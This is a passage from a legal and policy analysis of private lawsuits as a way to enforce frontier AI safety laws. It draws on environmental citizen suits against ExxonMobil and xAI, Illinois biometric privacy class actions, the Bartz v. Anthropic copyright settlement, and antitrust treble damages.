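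In 2000, the Supreme Court's Laidlaw decision made it easier for a polluter's neighbours to establish standing to sue. Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river, but people who lived nearby had stopped fishing and swimming there because they feared the pollution. Seven of the nine justices held that a reasonable fear of this kind was enough injury for standing. They also held that a penalty paid to the Treasury helps such plaintiffs because it deters the company from polluting again.

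Plaintiffs have more difficulty suing over violations that have ended. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Court read the Clean Water Act to allow citizen suits only over violations that are continuing or likely to recur. Congress relaxed this rule for the Clean Air Act in 1990, so citizens can now sue over past air violations if the company repeated them. But plaintiffs still need constitutional standing. In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had failed for years to file mandatory reports on its hazardous chemicals, then filed them all after receiving a citizen group's notice of intent to sue. The Court dismissed the suit because a penalty for a finished violation would have done nothing for the plaintiffs.

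Under *Steel Company*, if Congress let citizens sue over a missing safety report, a developer could wait for the notice, publish the report within 60 days and probably end the case. The public would get the report late, and the lawyers would usually get no fee. Even if the developer refused to publish, plaintiffs would have difficulty establishing standing. Someone who lives beside a data centre resembles the *Laidlaw* plaintiffs, but someone who worries that a model could help terrorists shares that worry with everyone else, which was the problem in *Lujan*. *TransUnion* has since made damages for an unrealised risk even harder to obtain.

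### Compliance reports as evidence

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which usually sets numerical limits on each pollutant. The factory must sample its own discharge by approved methods and report the results, often monthly. Knowingly falsifying a report is a crime, and the data are public. A plaintiff can therefore prove a violation by comparing the reported discharge with the permit limit. Most courts treat the report as an admission, so the company can contest little besides standing and the size of the penalty. The Clean Air Act came closer to this system in 1990, when Congress required large plants to hold operating permits, report deviations at least every six months and certify their compliance every year.

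The closest equivalent in AI would be a duty to publish a signed report for each new model, with penalties for false statements, giving the date and result of every test the developer promised in its safety framework. Anyone could then compare the report with the framework and spot a skipped test. California's published frameworks and model reports cover part of this, as will Illinois's audits, but incident reports under SB 53 stay confidential.

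Publishing more data would solve only part of the problem. A regulator writes a factory's pollution limits, while a frontier developer writes its own framework and can choose thresholds that are too vague to violate. Laboratories have standard methods for measuring mercury in water, but there is no comparable standard for measuring how much a model could help someone make a weapon. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability.

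### *Environment Texas v. ExxonMobil*

The longest-running test of the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit clause began in December 2010. Two non-profits, Environment Texas and the Sierra Club, sued ExxonMobil on behalf of members who lived near its refinery and chemical plants at Baytown, east of Houston. They relied largely on the company's own records of leaks, equipment failures and other unplanned releases. Texas requires plants to keep these records and to report larger releases. The claims covered October 2005 to September 2013, and KWBU (2025), a Texas public radio station, put the pollution released in that period at more than 10 million pounds.

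The appeals court called Exxon's history of repeated violations "undisputed", according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Appeals court upholds $14 million penalty for violations at ExxonMobil plant* (2024), so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the company had broken its permits. The parties fought for more than fourteen years about which violations private plaintiffs could sue over and what Exxon should pay.

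| Date | Court | Result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Trial judge | Ruled for Exxon | None |
| May 2016 | Court of appeals | Sent the case back | None yet |
| April 2017 | Trial judge | Found 16,386 days of violations | $19.95 million |
| July 2020 | Court of appeals | Sent the case back to decide which violations the plaintiffs could sue over | Undecided |
| March 2021 | Trial judge | Counted 3,651 days of violations | $14.25 million |
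| August 2022 | Court of appeals, three judges | Upheld the penalty, 2–1 | $14.25 million |
| December 2024 | Court of appeals, all 17 judges | Upheld the penalty | $14.25 million |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Refused to hear Exxon's appeal | $14.25 million |

In 2014 the trial judge, David Hittner, ruled that citizens could not sue over most of the recorded releases, and that he would not have imposed a penalty even if they could. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found legal errors in both conclusions. Hittner recounted in 2017 and found more days of violations than there were days in the eight-year period, because a plant can break several limits on the same day.

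He based the 2017 penalty on the $14.25 million he estimated that Exxon had saved by delaying pollution controls. He increased it by half and subtracted the $1.4 million that Exxon had already paid to public authorities:

$14.25 million × 1.5 − $1.42 million ≈ $19.95 million.

The 2020 appeal reduced the penalty by changing the rule on standing. Members of the two groups had testified about chemical smells, flares, haze and breathing problems. The appeals court held that they had to connect such injuries to each violation, so Hittner reviewed the records again and kept only the days on which a release could have contributed to those injuries. Exxon still objected, arguing that the neighbours had "correlated" their injuries with only five violations over 40 days, according to Maize's account of the litigation for Energy Central.

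All 17 Fifth Circuit judges reheard the case in May 2023 and decided it a year and a half later. Nine of them joined a one-paragraph opinion that upheld the penalty without substantive reasoning, according to Baker Botts' *Fifth Circuit Issues Splintered En Banc Decision on Citizen Suit Standing*. The plaintiffs won, but the precedent is weak. Exxon then asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Laidlaw* on penalties paid to the government, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the company. The Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025.

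The National Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law office, supplied most of the plaintiffs' legal team. Fee shifting let it seek payment from Exxon after winning, but it had to fund years of work first and would have earned nothing if the 2014 ruling had stood. A law firm that needed to profit from every case could hardly have accepted those terms.

Hittner refused to order changes at the plant or appoint an independent monitor. The main changes came from a 2012 agreement with the Texas environmental regulator, made while the suit was pending, in which Exxon agreed to spend about $20 million on projects to reduce unplanned releases and to pay preset penalties for future ones. The suit may have encouraged that agreement, but it is impossible to know how much. The same two groups obtained a clearer change from Shell, which settled a similar suit in 2009 by paying $5.8 million and promising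 to cut unplanned releases at its Deer Park plant by 80% within three years.

The final penalty was ten times what public authorities had collected for the same period, and Sierra Club's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rules against Exxon for fourth time* (2024) calls it the largest that any court has imposed in a Clean Air Act citizen suit. But it was roughly equal to Exxon's estimated savings and less than four hours of its 2024 profit. A company that had to give up only its savings, years later and only if somebody sued and won, would have little financial reason to comply.

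### How often citizens sue

Citizen suits against companies are rare. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) examines Justice Department data on environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016. Only 18% of the citizen suits were enforcement actions against private entities, and most of the rest challenged government decisions or policies. Even under the Clean Water Act, which produced the most suits against private entities, citizens filed 170 cases while state and federal officials took about 10,500 enforcement actions. Roughly 19,000 facilities held discharge permits, so a typical one had about a 1-in-1,800 chance of facing a citizen suit in a given year.

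Rea's research group assembled a larger set of 25,775 federal environmental cases from 1988 to 2022. Advocacy groups brought 26.2% of them, almost the same share as the federal government. They won about half of their cases, compared with about 70% for the government. Their record is weak evidence of how they fare against companies, because they sue the federal government more often than they sue firms. The number of federal environmental cases is also small and falling. In 2022, only 415 of 266,080 federal civil suits were environmental.

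The suits also tend not to happen where public enforcement is weakest. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found them concentrated in states where environmental programmes are strong and have public support. Rea found that advocacy groups sue mostly in the West and over land use, while toxic air pollution is disproportionately common in the Southeast. Gardner (2025) collected the notices citizens must send before suing under the Clean Water Act and found that enforcement depends on whether organised groups are present. These groups also choose their courts strategically, unlike people who sue only once. They are repeat players in Galanter's sense, so they have some of the advantages of large companies.

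Critics object that lawyers choose easy violations for the fees. The National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) argues that stormwater suits in California have become a recurring business for a few environmental groups and even fewer law firms. Fee shifting does reward simple cases, because a lawyer can prove a missed sample or an exceeded limit from public documents, while a complicated violation might require years of expert work.

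Defenders of citizen suits can answer that judges award fees only when plaintiffs succeed, and that missed samples matter because regulators and neighbours rely on the data. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also found that courts awarded fees at low and declining rates, which is evidence against a litigation boom. Even Reddy (2022), a lawyer at a firm that advises companies on environmental law, called their analysis "cogent" in *No Accounting for Accountability*. But the critics are probably right that plaintiffs would use an AI citizen-suit clause to sue over missing documents long before they sued over poor testing.

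### The gas turbines at xAI's data centres

The AI developer xAI already faces a citizen suit, though it concerns air pollution law rather than AI safety. The company, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The law firm said that xAI had installed at least 35 turbines at the first site without the necessary air permits. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines the following month.

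The lawsuit concerns turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which power the newer Colossus 2. The NAACP sent a notice on February 13, 2026, and filed its *Complaint* 60 days later, on April 14, accusing xAI and a subsidiary of running 27 turbines there without permits. The plaintiffs want the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). At that rate, one violation continuing for a year would bring about $45 million in penalties.

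The evidence was unusually easy to collect because turbines are visible from the air. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such machines need permits. Earthjustice, another non-profit law firm, represents the NAACP alongside the Southern Environmental Law Center and does not charge its clients.

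xAI argued that the turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. The state had accepted the first argument. In March 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator approved permanent turbines and let xAI use trailer-mounted ones in the meantime without air permits, according to a letter from Governor Tate Reeves described in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*. With the state on the company's side and no federal prosecution, a private suit was the only realistic way to test the exemption in court.

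In June the Justice Department moved to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. It argued that Grok supports military operations and that the government's decision not to enforce the law should bind private plaintiffs. This was the first time the United States had entered a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for dismissal, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA join any citizen suit, but it bars such a suit only when the government is already prosecuting the violation.

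Judge Debra Brown rejected the request on October 19. She let the government join the suit but found no reasonable reading of the Act that would allow the government to dismiss a citizen suit on its own (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Four days later, the government filed a claim asking her to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026).

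On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), her main conclusions were that the NAACP has standing under the Act, that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air pollution plan, and that the citizen-suit clause is constitutional because citizens who sue over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

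The constitutional argument could matter beyond this case. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in *Laidlaw* that citizen suits raised "difficult and fundamental" questions about executive power. Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus told the Associated Press that environmental lawyers had been waiting 26 years for a challenge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A Supreme Court ruling for xAI would endanger any citizen-suit clause Congress might write for AI, and frontier developers that supply the military could ask the government to end suits against them. Such a ruling would not necessarily affect a state law enforced in state court, because the argument concerns the powers of the federal executive.

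The suit has not yet reduced the number of turbines. xAI ran 18 at Southaven in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, two months after the NAACP sued, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May, and in late October its lawyers still described the plant as operating without permits.

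## Class actions with fixed damages: Illinois's biometric privacy law and the authors' case against Anthropic

Environmental citizen suits depend mostly on non-profits, whereas a class action for statutory damages can repay a commercial law firm for years of work against a very rich company. The best-known suits of this kind against technology companies were brought under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA. The Copyright Act also provides statutory damages, and a class action under it led Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion.

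### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois legislators passed the biometric privacy law after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by fingerprint and held thousands of their prints. People can't replace a stolen fingerprint the way they can a stolen card number.

*Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) divides the law into five duties. A company that holds biometric data, such as fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of facial geometry, must publish a policy on when it will destroy the data, and follow it. Before collecting the data, it must tell people what it is collecting and get their written consent. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data. It generally needs consent to share the data, and it must store the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry.

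The duties to publish a policy and obtain consent are procedural, like the duty to publish a safety framework under the frontier AI laws. A company can breach them even if no fingerprints leak, and it can usually comply with a web page and a form.

Unlike the frontier laws, BIPA lets any person "aggrieved" by a violation sue. A successful plaintiff can recover the greater of her actual loss or a fixed sum, which is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A judge can also order the company to change its practices and pay the plaintiff's lawyers. Even so, the law attracted little attention until 2015, when plaintiffs filed five class actions against Facebook and the photo-printing company Shutterfly, according to OnLabor's *The Biometric Information Privacy Act*.

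### How the possible damages grew and shrank

In 2014 a Six Flags amusement park near Chicago took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass. His mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued because the company had not obtained written consent, though she did not claim that anyone had misused the print. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a person is "aggrieved" and can sue if a company violates their rights under the state's biometric privacy law, even without further injury.

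In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, compared taking fingerprints without consent to trespass and allowed that claim. But it held that a plaintiff who complains only that a company has not published a retention policy lacks federal standing, because the company owes that duty to the public at large. She can still sue in state court because the Illinois legislature gave her the right to do so. A user complaining about a missing AI safety framework could face the same difficulty in federal court.

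In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court greatly increased what companies could owe. It first ruled that plaintiffs had five years to sue, not the one year the defendant had argued for. Two weeks later, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, it held by four votes to three that a company violates the law every time it scans a person's fingerprint without consent. The hamburger chain had required workers to scan their fingerprints to see their pay records and use its computers, and it estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion.

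The majority replied that legislators could change the law if they disliked the result, and that judges did not have to award the full amount because the law showed no intention to cause the "financial destruction of a business", as quoted in the National Law Review. Capitol Fax's *BIPA reforms surviving court challenges for now* (2024) reports that White Castle settled for $9.4 million. That was about $990 per worker before legal fees, close to the fixed sum for a single negligent violation. The $17 billion figure was a poor predictor of what the company would pay, although it must have strengthened the workers' bargaining position.

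The legislature amended BIPA in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The bill did not specify whether it applied to pending cases, so lawyers rushed to file suits between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026).

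Three federal trial judges decided that the amendment to Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply to pending cases, one of them after first ruling the other way, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. The Seventh Circuit reversed all three in *Clay v. Union Pacific* on April 1, 2026. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, because it left companies' duties alone and appeared in the section on damages, and Illinois courts generally apply such changes to pending cases. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that he had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times at Union Pacific's facilities. At $5,000 per scan, his claim would have been worth $7.5 million. The amendment allows him a single recovery of at most $5,000, unless he can prove a larger loss.

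The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and state judges can disagree. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appeals court had yet addressed the issue. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, note that smaller claims may now fall below the minimum amount for federal court. The Clay ruling could therefore send some plaintiffs to state courts, which it does not bind. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore also note that the amendment does not expressly limit damages for failing to publish a retention policy, profiting from the data, or storing it carelessly.

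The amendment gives little protection to a company with millions of users. In June 2026 a judge certified a class of Illinois consumers who say that Apple's Photos app makes "faceprints" of the people in their pictures and stores them on Apple's servers. The following month, the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal. According to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, the class could have 6.5 million members, and at $5,000 each Apple would owe $32.5 billion. Even at the $1,000 rate for negligent violations, it would owe $6.5 billion.

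Apple says it cannot read the data or link it to anyone's name. Similar arguments have worked for other companies. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California dismissed a claim over "face signatures" because the signatures could reveal at most a person's age and gender, not identity. The Seventh Circuit also upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone users, who had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

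### The number of suits and the money

The most quoted counts of BIPA suits come from business groups that want to limit the law, and they disagree. In *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, written for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, Harger counted 9 suits in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted nearly 300 in 2019, almost four times as many as in 2018, and more than 900 by September 2021. Harger's figure for 2018 is probably too low, because OnLabor reports more than 30 class actions by workers in Illinois state courts by 2017. *Rosenbach* clearly increased the number of suits, but a fourfold rise from 2018 to 2019 is more believable than a fifteenfold one.

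Most of the defendants were employers rather than technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) reports that workers suing over biometric time clocks accounted for 88% of the litigation in Harger's sample of 677 filings. But technology companies paid most of the largest settlements.

| Defendant | What the suit was about | Settlement | Approved |
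|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Recognising faces in users' photos | $650 million | 2021 |
| Google | Grouping faces in Google Photos | $100 million | 2022 |
| TikTok | Face data and other personal data (nationwide class) | $92 million | 2022 |
| BNSF Railway | Truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million | 2024 |
| Instagram | Recognising faces in users' photos | $68.5 million | 2023 |
| Clearview AI | Face database built from online photos | 23% of the company, worth an estimated $52 million | 2025 |

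BNSF is the only defendant that has gone to trial under the Illinois law. In 2022 a jury found that it had recklessly or intentionally violated the law 45,600 times, once for each driver, and the judge awarded $228 million. He later threw out the award because a jury should have decided the amount, and the parties settled for about a third of the original award, roughly $1,600 per driver before legal fees.

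In the suit against Facebook under the Illinois law, the size of each person's payment depended on how many people filed claims. The class had about 6.9 million members, so at $1,000 each the company could have owed $6.9 billion. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $550 million, and it raised this to $650 million after the judge questioned whether it was enough. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15%. About 1.6 million people filed claims and received nearly $400 each. If everyone eligible had filed, each would have received about $80.

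Lawyers typically take between 20% and 40% of a BIPA settlement, according to Ferrero. These fees have attracted firms that can sue a company like Facebook for years without being paid. They can also make a modest case against a small employer profitable.

### What the companies changed

The settlement required Facebook to turn off face recognition for users who had not opted in and to delete class members' face templates unless they consented to its keeping them. In November 2021, nine months after the judge approved the deal, Facebook announced that it would shut down the feature worldwide and delete more than a billion people's templates.

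The lawsuit may have led to the closure, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The settlement did not require Facebook to shut the feature down. Facebook had also agreed in 2019 to a federal order that restricted its use of face recognition and came with a $5 billion penalty. European regulators had criticized the technology, and the company cited public concern and uncertainty about future rules. The suit made the feature more expensive to keep, but if Illinois had been Facebook's only concern, it could have switched the feature off just in that state.

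Differences between states are better evidence of the laws' effect, because worries about reputation or federal regulators would have affected the whole country. In May 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, disabled some camera filters only in Illinois and Texas, the two states where it had faced biometric lawsuits. When it began testing face recognition to detect fraudulent celebrity advertisements in 2024, it left both states out of the planned worldwide expansion. Google doesn't offer the face recognition feature of its Nest cameras in Illinois. The laws almost certainly caused these decisions. However, the companies sometimes withheld features instead of asking for consent, and users in other states kept the features without the laws' protection.

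Clearview AI collected billions of photos from websites and sold police and businesses a tool for identifying the people in them. In May 2020, a few months after the first Illinois suits, it told a federal judge that it was cancelling the accounts of private businesses and of all customers in Illinois. It gave this as a reason for the judge not to issue an injunction, so the lawsuit very probably caused the change.

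The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) separately sued Clearview in state court without seeking damages. In their 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide, and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. The class action settlement, approved in 2025, gave victims a 23% stake because the company could not afford a large cash payment. They would be paid when the company went public or was sold, or from its revenue if a court-appointed official chose that option. Attorneys general from more than twenty states objected that the settlement did not restrict what Clearview could do and gave its victims an interest in its success. The ACLU suit changed the company's conduct more than the class action did. Stock may be a realistic form of payment for an AI start-up that cannot pay a large judgment in cash, but it makes the victims'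 compensation depend on the growth of the business that harmed them.

### Texas, where only the attorney general can sue

Texas passed a similar law in 2009. It requires a company to get a person's consent before capturing their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $25,000, but only the attorney general can sue. The state first used the law against Facebook in February 2022, according to Orrick's *No End in Sight* (2022). By then private plaintiffs had been suing the company under Illinois law for almost seven years, the Illinois settlement was a year old, and Facebook had announced it would end the feature.

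When Texas did sue, it recovered more. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years, which Ferrero describes as the largest state data privacy settlement to date. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, although that deal also covered location tracking and private browsing. Google said the deal required no new product changes. Meta paid about the same per resident in Illinois and Texas, roughly $50 and $45 respectively. The Texas money went to the state, and the people whose faces Facebook had scanned received nothing directly.

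The Texas cases show that an attorney general can make a very rich company pay without a private right of action. Texas also avoided the suits against small employers that have made BIPA unpopular with business. But the Texas law brought in nothing for its first twelve years, and a company that broke it then could reasonably have guessed that nobody would notice. Private lawyers had already shown in Illinois that such a case could succeed against Facebook, and Texas hired private trial firms to help with its own suit. A frontier AI law enforced only by attorneys general might lead to large recoveries, as the Texas law did after 2022, but it might also go unused for years first.

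### The argument over lawsuit abuse

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Goldberg and Hansen call BIPA the "poster child" for abusive suits by people who have suffered no injury. They want states to let only government lawyers enforce AI regulations, though people injured by AI could still sue under existing law.

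Their main argument is that a lawyer who earns money from every violation will look for small mistakes that a company has repeated many times. They cite California suits in the 1990s and early 2000s against car dealers who wrote "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate", and a woman who filed more than 600 disability access suits against hotels where she did not intend to stay. When the possible damages are large enough, a company may settle even if it has a good defence. The car dealer suits led California voters to adopt the 2004 limit on unfair competition claims.

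Goldberg and Hansen also argue that such lawsuits are an especially poor fit for AI. An error may come from the developer, the business using the model or a customer misusing it, and finding out which may take a long investigation. A regulator can investigate before deciding whether to punish anyone, and can give a careless company time to fix the problem. Goldberg and Hansen cite a 2021 statement by California's attorney general that 75% of companies that received a notice under the state's consumer privacy law came into compliance. They add that a class settlement could hurt people with real injuries by trading away their claims for a small payment.

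Both authors work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, and some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare an average payment of $506 per plaintiff with $11.5 million for the lawyers, both figures from Harger's study, but this sets one person's share against the fee for representing the whole class. If the lawyers' $11.5 million were a third of a settlement, the class would receive $23 million, twice the lawyers' fee and enough to pay about 45,000 people $506 each.

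In *Rosenbach*, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a joint brief that the law protects people's control over their own biometric data, so taking a fingerprint without consent is itself an injury. Advocates also argue that a stolen fingerprint may cause trouble years later, when the victim has no way to trace the theft, so waiting for visible damage would leave the law mostly unenforced. Victims can't count on an attorney general to act either, as the Texas law's first twelve years showed.

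The criticism is strongest for small employers and per-scan damages, and the 2024 amendment dealt with much of the per-scan problem. It is weaker for a company like Facebook, which appealed the class certification all the way to the Supreme Court before settling. The frontier laws apply only to companies that can afford to defend themselves, so abusive suits under them would be less likely to bankrupt a small business. Blame is also easier to assign under a duty to publish a document, since it is clear who failed to publish it. Goldberg and Hansen's objection is more persuasive for a duty to prevent harmful outputs.

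### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that fair use, the exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission, covered training the Claude models on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that it did not cover building a permanent library of pirated books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling still lets AI companies train on books they acquire legally.

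The following month Alsup certified a class of people who owned the rights to books in two of the pirated collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. These claims fitted a class action well because Anthropic had treated every book the same way, and the collections' catalogues could be matched with public copyright records. Alsup limited the class to books that had a standard identification number and had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Plaintiffs generally need timely registration to claim statutory damages, so many authors whose books Anthropic had pirated got nothing from the case. The final list had 482,460 works.

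The Copyright Act sets damages for each work rather than for each copy. The usual range is $750 to $30,000, but a court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had good reason to believe the copying was legal, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table multiplies these sums by the final number of works. The last column shows the chance of losing at which the expected damages would equal the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid.

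| Damages per work | Total | Chance of losing that makes $1.5 billion a fair price |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $96 million | Never |
| $750 | $362 million | Never |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% |

The most common award in copyright cases is $750 per work, and at that rate losing at trial would have cost Anthropic over $1.1 billion less than settling. It settled to avoid the small chance of a far larger award. The maximum award was more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised from investors when it announced the settlement in September 2025. A jury that thought the piracy was deliberate could have chosen any amount between the minimum and the maximum. The trial was due in December, and a federal appeals court had not yet decided whether to hear Anthropic's appeal of the class certification.

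The authors also had good reasons to settle. The appeals court could have broken up the class, and a higher court could have extended fair use to the pirated copies. Even a huge award would have been at risk, because courts have suggested that statutory damages for a very large class may be disproportionate enough to violate due process. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes such a warning from the Facebook case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup and signed the order on July 20, also mentioned that Anthropic's finances might change during years of appeals.

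Rights holders claimed payment for 91.3% of the listed works, whereas some estimates put typical participation in class settlements below 10%. They will receive about $3,127 per work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Publishers get half by default if their contracts are still in force, so Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

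The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.6 million, just under 7%. She multiplied the value of their time, about $27 million for some 34,000 hours including expected future work, by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk. The lawyers also recovered $2.6 million in expenses. If they had known these figures in advance, they could have expected to break even with a 29% chance of winning.

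In August 2026 two groups of lawyers appealed their exclusion from the fees, and a class member appealed the terms of the settlement. Anthropic is paying the settlement in instalments until September 2027.

### How Anthropic's conduct changed

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies of them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Some authors wanted the company to delete its models, license books or identify the sources of Claude's answers, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic says that none of its commercially released models was trained on the two collections. The authors gave up only claims about past copying, so they can still sue over future copying and over what the models write.

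Anthropic made its most important change in early 2024, months before the authors sued, when it began buying and scanning printed books. Alsup noted in his fair-use ruling that legal concerns had made the company less willing to use pirated books. The lawsuit therefore can't have caused the switch, but fear of being sued probably contributed to it.

The payment was also large enough to discourage piracy. Alsup had ruled that training on purchased books was legal, so Anthropic could have avoided liability for a book by buying a copy. Instead, it paid more than $3,000 per work, probably over a hundred times the price of a typical printed copy. Exxon's penalty in the Baytown case, by contrast, roughly equaled what the company had saved by polluting. But Anthropic's settlement does not bind other AI companies or set a precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy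 settlement* points out, and dozens of AI copyright suits are still going.

### From pirated books to safety duties

*Bartz* shows that private plaintiffs can win a very large settlement from a leading AI developer in about a year. ExxonMobil fought a citizen suit for more than fourteen years, and Walgreens fought a suit over its receipts for more than six. Anthropic agreed to settle about six weeks after Judge Alsup certified the class, because certification turned three authors' claims into a threat to the company's survival.

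Copyright law gave the authors several advantages that someone suing over AI safety would lack. Each book has an owner, whom the law treats as wronged by the copying. A public register helps to prove ownership, the downloaded files proved the copying, and Congress had already set damages per work. If a developer skips a promised test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, there may be no file that proves it and no particular person it has wronged. A legislature could set a sum per user, as some chatbot laws do, but the total would then depend on the product's popularity rather than the danger of the omission. At $1,000 per user, skipping a trivial test on a model with 100 million users would cost the developer $100 billion, while skipping a vital one on a model with 10,000 users would cost $10 million.

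Juries and judges could adjust for this if the statute gave them a range, as the Copyright Act does. Deciding who belongs in the class would be harder. The authors in *Bartz* had all suffered the same wrong, whereas an unsafe model might injure a few users badly and leave the rest unharmed. Under *TransUnion*, a federal court would probably exclude the unharmed users from a claim for damages, and each injured user would have to prove what the model did to them.

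## Private antitrust suits and wealthy plaintiffs

The authors who sued Anthropic could claim a fixed sum per book without proving what the piracy had cost them. Plaintiffs in a private antitrust suit have to prove their loss, but the court then triples it. Antitrust law prohibits cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and some ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly. Congress first offered victims triple damages in 1890, so these suits provide more than a century of experience with private enforcement against large companies.

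### Treble damages and who can claim them

Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone "injured in his business or property" by an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss (treble damages) plus a reasonable lawyer's fee. A winning defendant cannot recover its own fees. Private plaintiffs can also seek an injunction. By Shavell's formula, tripling gives companies the right incentive if violators pay for one violation in three.

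Two Supreme Court rulings from 1977 limit who can sue for antitrust damages. *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* generally reserves federal damages for people who bought directly from the violator, so a shopper who bought a price-fixed product from a retailer has to rely on state law. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat*, a rival bowling alley operator sued after Brunswick bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open. The Court rejected the claim because the operator's losses came from increased competition, which antitrust law exists to protect.

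A follow-on suit comes after a government case, and a stand-alone suit starts without one. A criminal conviction for price fixing counts as evidence of the violation in later private suits unless the defendant rebuts it, but a stand-alone plaintiff has to discover the cartel and prove it from the beginning.

### What private suits recover

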